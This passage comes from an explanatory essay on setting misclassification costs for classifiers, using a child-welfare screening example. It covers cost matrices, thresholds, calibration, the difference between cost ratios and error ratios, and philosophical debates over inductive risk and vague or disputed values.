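# Setting misclassification costs for classifiers when values are vague or disputed

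## What a misclassification cost is and how it sets a classifier's decisions

A classifier is a rule, now usually software fitted to past records, that sorts people or cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to identify loan applicants who are likely to default, and probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise offenders. When there are two classes, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake: a false positive, or false alarm, is a case it wrongly flags, and a false negative, or miss, is a case it wrongly fails to flag. The two mistakes seldom do equal harm. A misclassification cost is a number for how bad one of them is. Both costs are measured in the same unit, which can be money, lost time or the severity of an illness.

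Suppose a child-welfare agency receives 10,000 referrals (reports from teachers, doctors or neighbours that a child may be in danger) in a year, and in 1,000 of them the child is at risk. Software gives each referral a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the child is at risk, and the agency investigates every family whose score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a needless investigation, in which strangers question the parents and look round the bedrooms, and a false negative is a child left in danger. Nearly everyone at the agency would agree that a false negative is much worse, but they could agree on that and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

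### The cost matrix

The usual way to write such values down is a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each pairing of a decision with the truth. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out which matrices make sense and what decisions follow from them. For the agency the simplest version is this:

| | Child safe | Child at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agency leaves the family alone | 0 | r (false negative) |
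| Agency investigates | 1 (false positive) | 0 |

We set the cost of one needless investigation to 1, so the only unknown is how many needless investigations would be as bad as leaving one child in danger. This number is the cost ratio, r, which is the cost of a false negative (a child left in danger) divided by the cost of a false positive (a needless investigation).

Setting the cost of right decisions to zero is a convenience. A justified investigation also takes staff time and distresses a family, but the decision depends on how much worse a mistake is than the right decision about the same child. Suppose that any investigation costs 1, justified or not, and that leaving a child in danger costs 11. A miss is then 10 worse than a justified investigation, and a needless investigation is 1 worse than leaving a safe family alone, so r is 10. Elkan requires only that the wrong decision cost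 more than the right one in each column. If a needless investigation were no worse than leaving a safe family alone, the agency would do best to investigate everybody, whatever their scores.

The four cells are easy to fill in badly. The German credit data, a public set of loan records, comes with a cost matrix that assigns 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal moves no money whatever the applicant would have done, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the lost loan. If a bank has one customer of each of the four kinds, it gains 1 on the loan that is repaid and loses 5 on the one that isn't, so it ends 4 down. If it has four customers who all borrow and repay, it ends 4 up. The two results differ by 8,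 but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The slip makes the bank's accounts wrong but doesn't change its lending decisions. In a corrected matrix, with 0 for either kind of refusal, 5 for a default and minus 1 for a repaid loan, lending to a defaulter is still 5 worse than refusing him, and refusing a good customer is still 1 worse than lending to him, so r is 5 either way. Baselines therefore matter little to an organisation that only wants to know whom to flag, but it needs to get them right to judge whether the system is worth running at all. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the popular programming library scikit-learn, uses the same data and the same five-to-one cost ratio.

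### From the cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose that a referral has a score of p, and that p really is the probability that the child is at risk. If the agency investigates, the visit is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. If the agency leaves the family alone, it misses a child in danger with probability p, at an expected cost of p × r. Investigating is at least as cheap when

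1 − p ≤ p × r,

and solving for p gives

p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

At r = 1 the threshold is 0.5. At r = 10 it is one in eleven, or 0.091, so an agency that thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should investigate some families even when the odds are ten to one that the child is safe. It can be right to act as if one thing were true when the opposite is more probable, which Elkan regards as the essence of the subject. A bank reasons the same way when it holds up a large card payment that it knows is most likely legitimate.

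Only the ratio of the two costs affects the classifier's decisions. If the agency priced a needless investigation at £2,000 and a miss at £20,000, both sides of the comparison would grow by the same factor and the threshold would stay at one in eleven. In Elkan's phrase, a two-by-two cost matrix has essentially one degree of freedom when it comes to decisions. Whoever supplies the ratio therefore doesn't need to say what a child's safety is worth in pounds. Some authors, including Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, scale the two costs to add up to 1, which makes the best threshold equal to the cost of a false positive.

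The ratio r can also be less than 1. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) provisionally treats a false positive, a defendant wrongly predicted to miss a court date, as twice as costly as a false negative. This makes r one half and the threshold two in three.

The formula assumes that the agency can decide each referral separately. Flores and colleagues distinguish such decisions from those made under a fixed quota. If the agency's cost ratio r justified 4,000 investigations but it had staff for only 500, it would investigate the 500 referrals with the highest scores, and raising r further would not change which ones it chose.

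### Why the scores must be calibrated

The derivation treated the score as a true probability. This is justified only if scores are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies. For example, one in five families with a score of 0.2 should have a child at risk. Many classifiers are not calibrated. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that boosted decision trees tend to be under-confident, with scores too near the middle, while modern neural networks tend to be over-confident.

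Suppose the software gives a score of 0.2 to a group of families in which only one in twenty has a child at risk. With r at 10, the agency investigates them all, because 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.091. The expected cost is 0.95 per family, whereas leaving them alone would have an expected cost of 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. The difference of 0.45 is the agency's regret, the extra expected cost of using one threshold or model instead of the best available one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a general formula for it. Regret from miscalibration arises only where the faulty score puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, and it grows with the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. If the families' true rate were 0.4, a score of 0.2 would be badly wrong but harmless at r = 10, because both numbers are above the threshold.

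The agency has two remedies. It can look up in past records how often cases with each score turned out positive and replace the scores with those frequencies. Or it can keep the raw scores and move the threshold to the score where the true frequency is one in eleven, provided that higher scores go with higher frequencies. Elkan recommended moving the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, an older and simpler type whose scores are too extreme but mostly in the right order. Both remedies take the same work, because both need those frequencies. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that anyone with calibrated scores knows where to move the threshold when the cost ratio changes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that the formula guarantees little without calibration.

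A calibrated score is accurate only on average, though. Half of the families with a score of 0.2 might have a true risk of 0.02 and the other half a risk of 0.38. The score would still be calibrated, but the agency would investigate everyone in the group, and half of its visits would go to homes that it should have left alone. No threshold can separate the two halves, because they share a score, so the agency would need a better model to tell them apart.

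### Four cost ratios and 10,000 referrals

Suppose the agency's scores are calibrated and follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.1, as calibration requires if 1,000 children in 10,000 are at risk. Half the scores are below 0.075, and very few families score high. The share of referrals with a score above t is (1 − t)^9, and the share with a score above t and a safe child is 0.9 × (1 − t)^10. These two expressions give every expected count in the table, rounded to whole families.

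| Cost ratio r | Threshold | Families flagged | False positives | Misses | False positives per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 20 | 9 | 989 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 1,938 | 1,454 | 515 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 4,241 | 3,470 | 229 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 6,446 | 5,525 | 79 | 70 |

The same software, given the same information about the same families, sends investigators to either 20 homes or 6,446, depending only on the value of r.

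An agency that asks for the most accurate classifier without discussing costs gets the policy in the row for r = 1. Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. It counts both kinds of error equally, so maximising it sets r at 1. In the table, that policy classifies about 90.0 per cent of referrals correctly, slightly more than investigating nobody would, but it misses 989 of the 1,000 children. The policy for r = 10 finds 771 of them but classifies only 63 per cent of referrals correctly.

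Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, as Elkan notes, so they implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. This is also the default in scikit-learn, although according to its own tutorial it is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. According to the court study, researchers who accept the defaults of ordinary logistic regression software accept a cost ratio of 1 to 1, usually against the preferences of the people who will use the forecasts. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was still the most common measure, with a share above 50 per cent, at both ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability. They observe that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

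### The cost ratio is not the error ratio

The last column of the table is the error ratio, the number of false positives for each false negative. It measures the errors the agency made, whereas r is a valuation, and the two numbers differ. The agency makes about 15 false positives per false negative at r = 10 and fewer than three at r = 5.

They differ because r sets how many needless investigations the agency will accept per child found at the threshold, while the error ratio compares total errors on both sides of it. If eleven families all score exactly one in eleven, investigating them means ten needless visits and one child found. At r = 10, those ten visits count as much as missing the child, so investigating and not investigating are equally good. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* states the general condition that either decision has the same expected value for cases at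 the threshold. Investigating families with higher scores means fewer than ten needless visits per child found, and investigating families with lower scores means more. When the agency moves from r = 10 to r = 20, it makes 2,055 more needless investigations and finds 150 more children. That is about 14 needless investigations per additional child, which falls between 10 and 20 as it should.

The error totals depend on how the software distributes its scores. Suppose the agency used a different program that scored 1,000 referrals at 0.5 and the other 9,000 at 0.056. At r = 10, it would flag the 1,000, half of them wrongly, and miss 500 children. The error ratio would now be 1, even though nobody's values had changed.

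Lawyers have long confused the two ratios, partly because of William Blackstone's maxim, in his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If a conviction is the flag, a false positive is an innocent person convicted and a miss is a guilty person acquitted. Read as a valuation, the maxim makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so r is one tenth and jurors should convict when they are at least 91 per cent certain of guilt. Many legal scholars took this threshold from Blackstone and assumed that using it would also lead to ten guilty people going free for every innocent person imprisoned.

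DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91 per cent standard does not guarantee Blackstone's ratio of errors. The ratio can take any value, depending on how well juries tell the innocent from the guilty and what share of defendants are guilty. A court that tried 1,000 defendants, each guilty with a probability of 95 per cent, would convict them all. About 50 innocent people would go to prison and no guilty person would escape, which is the reverse of what Blackstone wanted, even though every verdict was consistent with his valuation.

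His wording expresses a preference as a head count, which a reader can easily mistake for a target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* warns against the same mistake with a threshold of 0.9 and a ratio of nine to one. It adds that a threshold determines only the expected errors, and that the actual errors may differ. DeKay accepts thresholds but objects to wanting a particular error ratio.

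In criminal risk assessment, the term "cost ratio" can reflect this confusion. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) define it as the number of false negatives divided by the number of false positives, or the inverse. They imagine 1,000 women on parole, for whom an algorithm makes 200 errors of each kind, and conclude that the two errors are equally costly. For men, they double the number who fail on parole and keep both error rates at 40 per cent. The algorithm now makes 400 false negatives and 200 false positives, so they conclude that a false positive is twice as costly as a false negative for men. But the two groups differ only in how many people fail on parole.

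In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) tuned a model on real probation records. For illustration, they counted forecasting no arrest for someone whom the police later arrest for a violent crime (a miss) as equal to five false alarms, which are forecasts of violence for people who are not arrested. They then weighted the training data until the ratio of false alarms to misses was close to 5 to 1. In a test sample of 51,277 probationers, the model produced 3,753 false alarms and 682 misses. That is 5.5 false alarms per miss, which they interpret as what one miss is "worth" in false alarms.

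Error counts are a poor gauge of r. If the child-welfare agency adjusted its software until it saw ten false alarms per miss, its threshold would be 0.107, which is best for a cost ratio of 8.4. If it aimed for equal numbers of both errors, it would be acting on a ratio of 3.4. Counts still carry some information about values, since with a given model a higher r brings more false alarms and fewer misses. An agency also has to staff the investigations and defend the errors, and a director who expects 4,241 investigations may well reconsider r.

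### Vague, disputed and noisy costs

All of this assumes that somebody has a value for r. Often nobody has one exact number to give, and the reasons vary.

A value is vague when even one person's version of it doesn't determine an exact cost ratio. In a 1970 opinion that DeKay quotes, Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court traced proof beyond reasonable doubt to the judgement that convicting an innocent man is "far worse" than letting a guilty one go. Cost ratios of one fifth and one twentieth both fit those words, but they give thresholds of 83 and 95 per cent. The ratios that fit a value equally well are called its admissible ratios. Even an exact figure can express a vague value. The legal scholar Michael Risinger, quoted in Quantitative Jurisprudence's *Blackstone’s Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence*, thinks that Blackstone's figure of ten meant only that one error is much worse than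 the other.

A value is disputed when different people hold different ratios, each perhaps firmly. American courts have put different numbers into Blackstone's maxim, from 1 in Florida to 100 in Oklahoma, according to a count reported in *Quantitative Jurisprudence*. Treated as cost ratios, these two numbers give thresholds of 50 and 99 per cent. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, want courts to turn such pronouncements into percentages for jurors, which would make the disagreement between states exact but would not reduce it. People can also disagree because different errors harm them. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, describe lenders who are concerned with the cost of a default and applicants who fear an undeserved refusal.

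A cost is noisy when the stated figure varies with the occasion, the question or the person asked, even though the value behind it may stay the same. On Monday, a supervisor at the child-welfare agency might say she would accept ten needless investigations to find one child in danger, which is a cost ratio of 10. On Friday, asked how likely danger must be before she would send an investigator, she might say one in five, which implies a ratio of 4. Her values may not have changed, and she may just have no practice in turning a ratio into a probability. Asking her more questions would help, because such errors tend to cancel out over many answers. But averaging Florida's number with Oklahoma's would yield a ratio that neither court has endorsed.

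## Philosophical arguments: whose judgement the costs express, and whether vague values yield a number

Whoever builds a classifier can usually set r without asking anyone, and often does so by leaving the software's default unchanged. Long before machine learning, philosophers debated a similar power when they asked whether scientists have to make ethical judgements to do science. That debate bears on who should choose r. Philosophers of value have argued separately about whether a phrase like "much worse" determines a number, and some lawyers think that nobody should put a number on certain errors.

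### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on evidence that falls short of proof. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this risk requires scientists to make ethical judgements. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

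By the threshold formula, if selling a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad as scrapping a good one, the inspector should scrap any batch with at least a one in 1,000 chance of being poisonous. If selling bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, he can sell any batch with less than a one in five chance of being bad. Rudner observed that statisticians commonly used significance levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent out of custom. He thought that a scientist who follows such a custom still makes a value judgement, but without noticing. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded before they concluded that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them the question in that form.

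Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. Suppose that tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child with it and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will get the vaccine. If he accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, he serves one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it would be wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey's solution is that the scientist reports the probability, and the doctor and the vet apply their own values to it.

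Calibrated scores allow the same division of labour. The child-welfare agency could apply a threshold of 0.091 to its software's scores, while a charity that offers parents voluntary help could apply a threshold of 0.01 to the same scores, because a false positive there leads only to an unwanted phone call.

Rudner had already answered this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgements. Jeffrey replied that accepting that hypothesis is no more the scientist's business than accepting any other, but he counted the objection among the strongest against his view. He was also less sure of his solution than later summaries suggest. He wrote that he seemed "to have been driven" to it and that it faced "great difficulties", including the lack of a satisfactory theory of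 how evidence makes a hypothesis probable. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that Jeffrey's real point was that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's job.

Jeffrey's proposal works only if scientists can arrive at the probability without weighing the consequences of error. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that they often can't, because they risk error when they choose a method, classify their observations and interpret the results. One of her cases is a cancer study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, published by Dow Chemical toxicologists in 1978. Regulators relied on the study, which counted tumours on slides of rats' livers. A pathologist recounted the tumours on the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry.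 The three counts differed, and the panel's members disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes. After the 1990 recount, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make few false positives but miss more cancers, which puts the public at some risk. One who calls them all cancerous will burden industry with rules it may not need. Douglas holds that, because the slides don't settle the borderline cases, pathologists must consider which mistake would be worse. She gives values only this indirect role, so wanting to find a tumour is no reason to report one.

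The labels on training data pose the same problem. Suppose 100 referred families have the same score, and caseworkers found a child clearly at risk in 8 of them and couldn't decide about another 4. If they recorded the doubtful cases as "at risk", the calibrated score is 0.12, and an agency that sets r at 10 investigates all 100 families. If they recorded them as "safe", the calibrated score is 0.08, and the agency investigates none. And if the caseworkers wrote "at risk" because a miss is the worse mistake, the agency counts that reason twice, first in the labels and again in the threshold.

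Douglas points out that a pathologist's bias can do little harm if it affects all slides equally, because the study only compares dosed rats with undosed ones. In the dioxin study it didn't affect them equally, since most borderline growths were in the rats on high doses. A bias among caseworkers would do harm even if it affected all cases equally, because the agency compares each score with a fixed threshold.

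### Models that report only probabilities

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to classifiers. He argues that training data never determine a single model, because modellers who make different assumptions can fit different models to the same data. Modellers therefore have to make choices that the data don't settle, including the cost of each error. His example is software that approves or refuses credit applications. A bank that values security over risk-taking will think it worse to lend to a defaulter than to refuse a good customer, which puts r above 1. A bank that prefers risk-taking will put r below 1. Changing the ratio used in training changes the weights given to an applicant's income, savings and so on, so the two banks would get different models from the same records. Karaca concludes that modellers must make social value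 judgements, guided by how much risk the model's users can tolerate.

Karaca sees this as a conflict with Jeffrey, though he agrees with Jeffrey that measuring how well a model fits test data involves no social values. But the model in Karaca's example only answers "accept" or "refuse". Classifiers can also report probabilities, as he mentions in a footnote, and then the modeller can fit the scores without a cost ratio and let each bank choose a threshold. Somebody still has to choose the ratio, but it can be the bank, as Jeffrey would have wanted. So Karaca's argument doesn't show that modellers must set error costs when their models report calibrated probabilities.

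Sterkenburg's analysis also casts doubt on the role that Karaca gives to the limits of data. He treats the choice of outputs and of the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training, as part of stating the problem. Data can fail to determine an answer only once the problem has been stated. On this view, modellers would need values to set r even if their data were complete. An agency with a perfect record of every family would still have to decide how many needless investigations are as bad as one child left in danger. Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that learning algorithms are free of values, because he thinks it is hard in real systems to separate the statement of the problem from the design of the algorithm.

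Even a modeller who reports only probabilities has to make judgements about labels and, because data and time are limited, about where the scores should be most accurate. If an agency's r is between 5 and 20, its threshold must lie between 0.048 and 0.167, so accuracy matters most in that range. A modeller who concentrates on that range and accepts cruder scores around 0.5 is relying on a rough idea of the agency's values. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues more generally that values enter through design choices inside a program as well as through its data and the decisions based on it. Sterkenburg reports her example of a program that recognises people in images. Its designers can tolerate more mistakes if it turns on office lights than if it keeps a car from hitting pedestrians.

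The form of a classifier's output also affects whose judgement the costs express. Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that designers of software that predicts reoffending make trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decision-makers do. He discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consider a commercial program's score in sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. If such a program reports only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, its makers have already chosen two thresholds. A judge who treats "high" as a reason for prison adopts their cost ratio, probably without knowing what it is. If the program reported a calibrated probability instead, the judge could apply her own cost ratio.

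Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons when they communicate their results. Modellers are often in that position because few of their clients know what to do with a probability. They can still let their clients choose r if they supply calibrated scores and explain how they labelled doubtful cases.

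### What "much worse" could mean

Suppose the director of the child-welfare agency makes the choice. She is certain that leaving a child in danger is at least five times and at most twenty times as bad as a needless investigation. She says she can't tell whether it is ten times as bad. Accounts of her situation differ over whether further thought could produce a number.

The simplest view is that her values fix an exact ratio, say 13.2, and she doesn't know it. Timothy Williamson defended a general theory of this kind in *Vagueness* (1994), arguing that even words like "heap" have sharp boundaries, which we can't discover. If he is right, the director knows only that her ratio lies between 5 and 20, and asking her more questions is a way of estimating a number that already exists.

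On a second account, her values fix only a set of admissible ratios, none of which is the true one. Kit Fine developed the logic for this, called supervaluationism, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). A vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The agency should investigate a family with a score of 0.3" is true, because it holds for every ratio from 5 to 20. The same statement about a score of 0.1 is neither true nor false, because it holds only for ratios of 9 or more. The theory also has the hard-to-accept consequence that "There is an exact number of needless investigations that equals one miss" is true, because it holds on every precise version of the director's values, although no specific number can truly be said to equal one miss.

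A third group of philosophers would say that no common scale can rank the director's options. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The director could then say that ten needless investigations are neither worse than one miss, nor less bad, nor equally bad. On the second account, she could not reject any of these three comparisons, because each is true under some admissible ratio.

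The usual argument for incommensurability supposes that one option is made slightly better or, in this case, slightly worse. The director compares one miss with ten needless investigations and judges neither to be worse. If they were equally bad, eleven needless investigations would be worse than the miss, but she doesn't believe that they are. So the miss and the ten investigations are not equally bad, even though neither is worse.

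This shows that the director doesn't regard the two as equal, but an exact ratio could still exist. If her true ratio were 13.2, both ten and eleven needless investigations would be less bad than a miss, and she would hesitate only because she didn't know the ratio. To rule this out, one has to assume that she knows everything relevant and that her considered judgement settles the matter. Those assumptions are easier to accept if r represents her own preferences than if it is meant to be a moral fact about children and families, which she could get wrong.

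Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks that such options can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she proposed a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called being "on a par". Her argument for it proceeds in small steps. One needless investigation is clearly comparable with one miss, since it is much less bad. Adding another needless investigation surely can't make the comparison impossible, so two are also comparable with a miss, as are three, and eventually ten. But this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does.

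John Broome argued in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that hard comparisons are just vague. Suppose a miss is compared with one needless investigation, then with two, and so on up to forty. The miss is worse than one investigation, but forty investigations are worse than the miss. If there were a middle stretch in which it is definitely false that either is worse, it would presumably have blurred edges. Near the upper edge, say at 19 investigations, it would be false that the miss is worse but unclear whether the investigations are. Broome holds that if one of two claims is false and the other isn't, the balance favours the other, so the 19 investigations would be worse after all. That would leave a sharp edge, which is hard to believe in, so he concludes that there is no such stretch. Erik Carlson and other critics reject the step from "not false" to "true".

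An agency doesn't have to wait for this debate to be settled before setting up its software. On all these accounts, the director's values settle what to do outside the range from 5 to 20, and she can't tell what they require inside it. The accounts differ mainly on what would help her. If her values fix a single ratio that she doesn't know, asking her more questions should narrow the range. If they fix only a set of ratios, more questions will remove some noise from her answers and then stop helping. If the options are on a par, she may have to commit to one, as Chang has suggested in later work, for instance by making hers an agency that visits when in doubt.

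### Deciding within the range

Of the agency's 10,000 referrals, the software can flag the 1,938 families with scores above one in six (the threshold for r = 5) and leave alone the 3,554 with scores below one in 21 (the threshold for r = 20), because every admissible ratio gives the same decision in those cases. The other 4,508 families, about 45 per cent, have scores in between. They include some 436 of the 1,000 children at risk, so the agency can't dismiss them as a few leftover cases.

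The agency could use any admissible ratio for each decision, on the ground that none is better supported than the others. Each decision would then be permissible on its own, but together they could be worse than an alternative on every ratio. Suppose a supervisor uses a ratio of 20 on Monday and investigates 100 families who each have a score of 0.06. On Friday she uses a ratio of 5 and leaves alone 100 families who each have a score of 0.15. On average, she makes 94 needless investigations and misses 15 children. Investigating only the second group would have led to 85 needless investigations and 6 missed children. The agency can avoid this problem by picking one ratio and keeping to it, though it then has to admit that its choice was partly arbitrary.

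Another rule is to minimise the worst regret across the admissible ratios, where regret is a decision's expected cost minus that of the best decision at the same ratio. Take a family with a score of 0.08. If the agency investigates, its regret is greatest when r is 5. The expected cost is then 0.92, compared with 0.40 for leaving the family alone, so the regret is 0.52. If the agency does nothing, its regret is greatest when r is 20. The expected cost is then 1.60, compared with 0.92 for investigating, so the regret is 0.68. Under this rule, the agency should therefore investigate. The two worst regrets are equal at a score of 0.074, which is the threshold for r = 12.5, the midpoint of the range.

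The midpoint depends only on the ends of the range. If the director had given 30 as her upper limit, the midpoint would be 17.5, even if she thought 30 barely defensible. The answer also depends on whether the agency applies the rule to one family at a time or to a whole year's policy. If it takes one family at a time, it judges the regret of visiting as if r were 5 and the regret of not visiting as if r were 20, though r can't be both. If it instead chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all 10,000 referrals, it must assume the same r for every family in each comparison. The best threshold is then 0.085, which corresponds to a ratio of 10.8. The agency would investigate about 490 fewer families than if it took them one at a time, and would no longer investigate the one with a score of 0.08.

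The statistician Abraham Wald proposed an older rule, to minimise the worst possible loss. If the agency counts costs in needless investigations, every policy has its greatest loss at r = 20, so the rule chooses the policy that is best at the top of the range. Jeffrey discussed Wald's rule as a way of choosing between hypotheses, and objected that it has each experimenter act as if this were the worst of all possible worlds for him. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but wrote that an account of when it is wise was missing.

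Someone who believes in an unknown true ratio can instead assign probabilities to the candidate ratios and use the probability-weighted average. This uses all of the director's opinions, including her doubts about the extremes, but it requires more exact numbers than she has. If she spreads her confidence evenly from 5 to 20, the average is 12.5. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 5 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 20, the average is 10.8. Both are ways to express ignorance about the ratio, but they lead to different decisions about the family with a score of 0.08. The average also depends on which error serves as the unit. The problem is deeper on the second account of "much worse", where there is no true ratio for her to be uncertain about and her weights would be one more value judgement.

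Finally, the software could pass the unclear cases to a person, which helps if that person can learn something new. A call to the child's school might show that a family with a score of 0.08 has a risk of 0.02 or 0.3, and either would take it out of the unclear range. A caseworker who learns nothing new faces the same vague value as the director, and is more likely to decide similar cases differently from one day to the next. Passing on 4,508 cases also takes time, during which the agency is in effect leaving those families alone.

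All of these rules take the limits of 5 and 20 as exact, but the director would find it no easier to defend 20 against 21 than to choose a single ratio. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The set therefore replaces one number that she can't justify with two. If the upper limit were 30, the share of unclear families would rise from 45 to 55 per cent. Still, a small error in one of the limits does less harm than a small error in a single ratio, because it moves some families between "clear" and "unclear" rather than between a visit and no visit. With the set, the agency can also see which decisions depend on the exact value of r, and the director can stop arguing about that value for more than half of the referrals.

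### Objections to pricing errors

Some people object to assigning any cost, vague or exact, to an error. The best-known statement of this view in law is Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). Other lawyers had proposed using probability theory in court, and one of them, John Kaplan, had derived the probability needed for a conviction from the costs of the two wrong verdicts, by the same reasoning that gives 1/(1+r). Tribe feared that numerical evidence would crowd out other evidence. He also thought that trials express respect for the accused as well as sorting the guilty from the innocent, and that telling jurors to convict despite a measured doubt that society has decided to accept changes what trials express. Every legal system convicts some innocent people even though its juries try to make no mistakes, but Tribe thought this was very different from instructing juries to aim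 for an error rate of 1 per cent.

Part of his objection doesn't apply to software. A court can tell jurors to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and a juror can convict without thinking of a number. A classifier needs a numerical threshold, so somebody has to set one, whether or not the agency publishes it. But his claim that a decision's value depends partly on how people reach it still applies. Parents may reasonably mind an investigation prompted by a statistical score more than one prompted by a teacher seeing bruises, even if both visits turn out to be needless.

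On a more radical view, people have rights that no number of lesser harms can outweigh. If children have such a right to protection, no number of needless investigations could be as bad as leaving one child in danger, so r is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the agency must investigate every family with any risk. If parents have an equally absolute right not to be investigated without cause, r is zero and the agency may act only when it is certain. The agency can't respect both rights in full, because it is seldom certain whether a child is in danger.

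A defender of rights can answer that a right forbids only actions that are too likely to violate it. The agency might then be free to leave a family alone if the risk to the child is below 5 per cent, without weighing that risk against anything. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that, on such views, actions that are permissible one by one can be forbidden together. If the agency leaves alone 100 families with a risk of 4 per cent each, and the risks are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one child is in danger. The defender has to say whether the limit applies to each decision or to all of them together, and a policy carried out by software is plausibly a single decision about everyone it covers. An agency that minimises expected cost avoids this problem because expected costs add up across decisions.

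Economists and statisticians usually reply to all such objections that people who refuse to state a cost ratio still imply one when they choose a threshold, because any threshold t is optimal for a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t. An agency that investigates families with a score of at least 0.2 behaves as if one miss were as bad as four needless investigations, even if its director says children are priceless. This reply is useful because a director who finds four shockingly low has a reason to lower the threshold.

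But the reply works only if the agency chose its threshold to minimise expected cost, and agencies can set thresholds in other ways. If the agency has staff for only 500 investigations, the lowest score it acts on will be about 0.28. The implied ratio of 2.5 then reflects the agency's budget and isn't evidence of how much anyone there cares about children.

The assumption can also fail because the agency cares about something besides errors. Suppose it refuses to investigate a family whose score of 0.3 comes mostly from living in a poor neighbourhood, but investigates a family with a score of 0.1 after a teacher reports bruises. The refusal implies a ratio below 2.3 and the investigation implies one of at least 9, so no single ratio fits both. A critic who considers only expected errors would call this inconsistent. The director could answer, as Tribe might, that a poor neighbourhood is the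 wrong sort of reason for searching a home. The critic could restore consistency by adding a cost for investigations made on such grounds. But if he may add a new cost whenever a decision doesn't fit, he can make almost any pattern of decisions look like cost minimisation, and we then learn little about how bad the errors are from the claim that every threshold implies a cost ratio.

It is therefore better to ask an agency whether it accepts the implied ratio than to treat the ratio as a finding about its values. The agency can then accept the ratio, change the threshold, or object that the ratio leaves out a consideration, provided it can name that consideration.

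### One vague person or several who disagree

So far the range from 5 to 20 has reflected one director's uncertainty about r. It could also reflect a disagreement between two groups that are each certain, such as a parents' association that puts r at 5 and a children's charity that puts it at 20. The thresholds and the 4,508 families between them would be the same, but the agency's position would be different.

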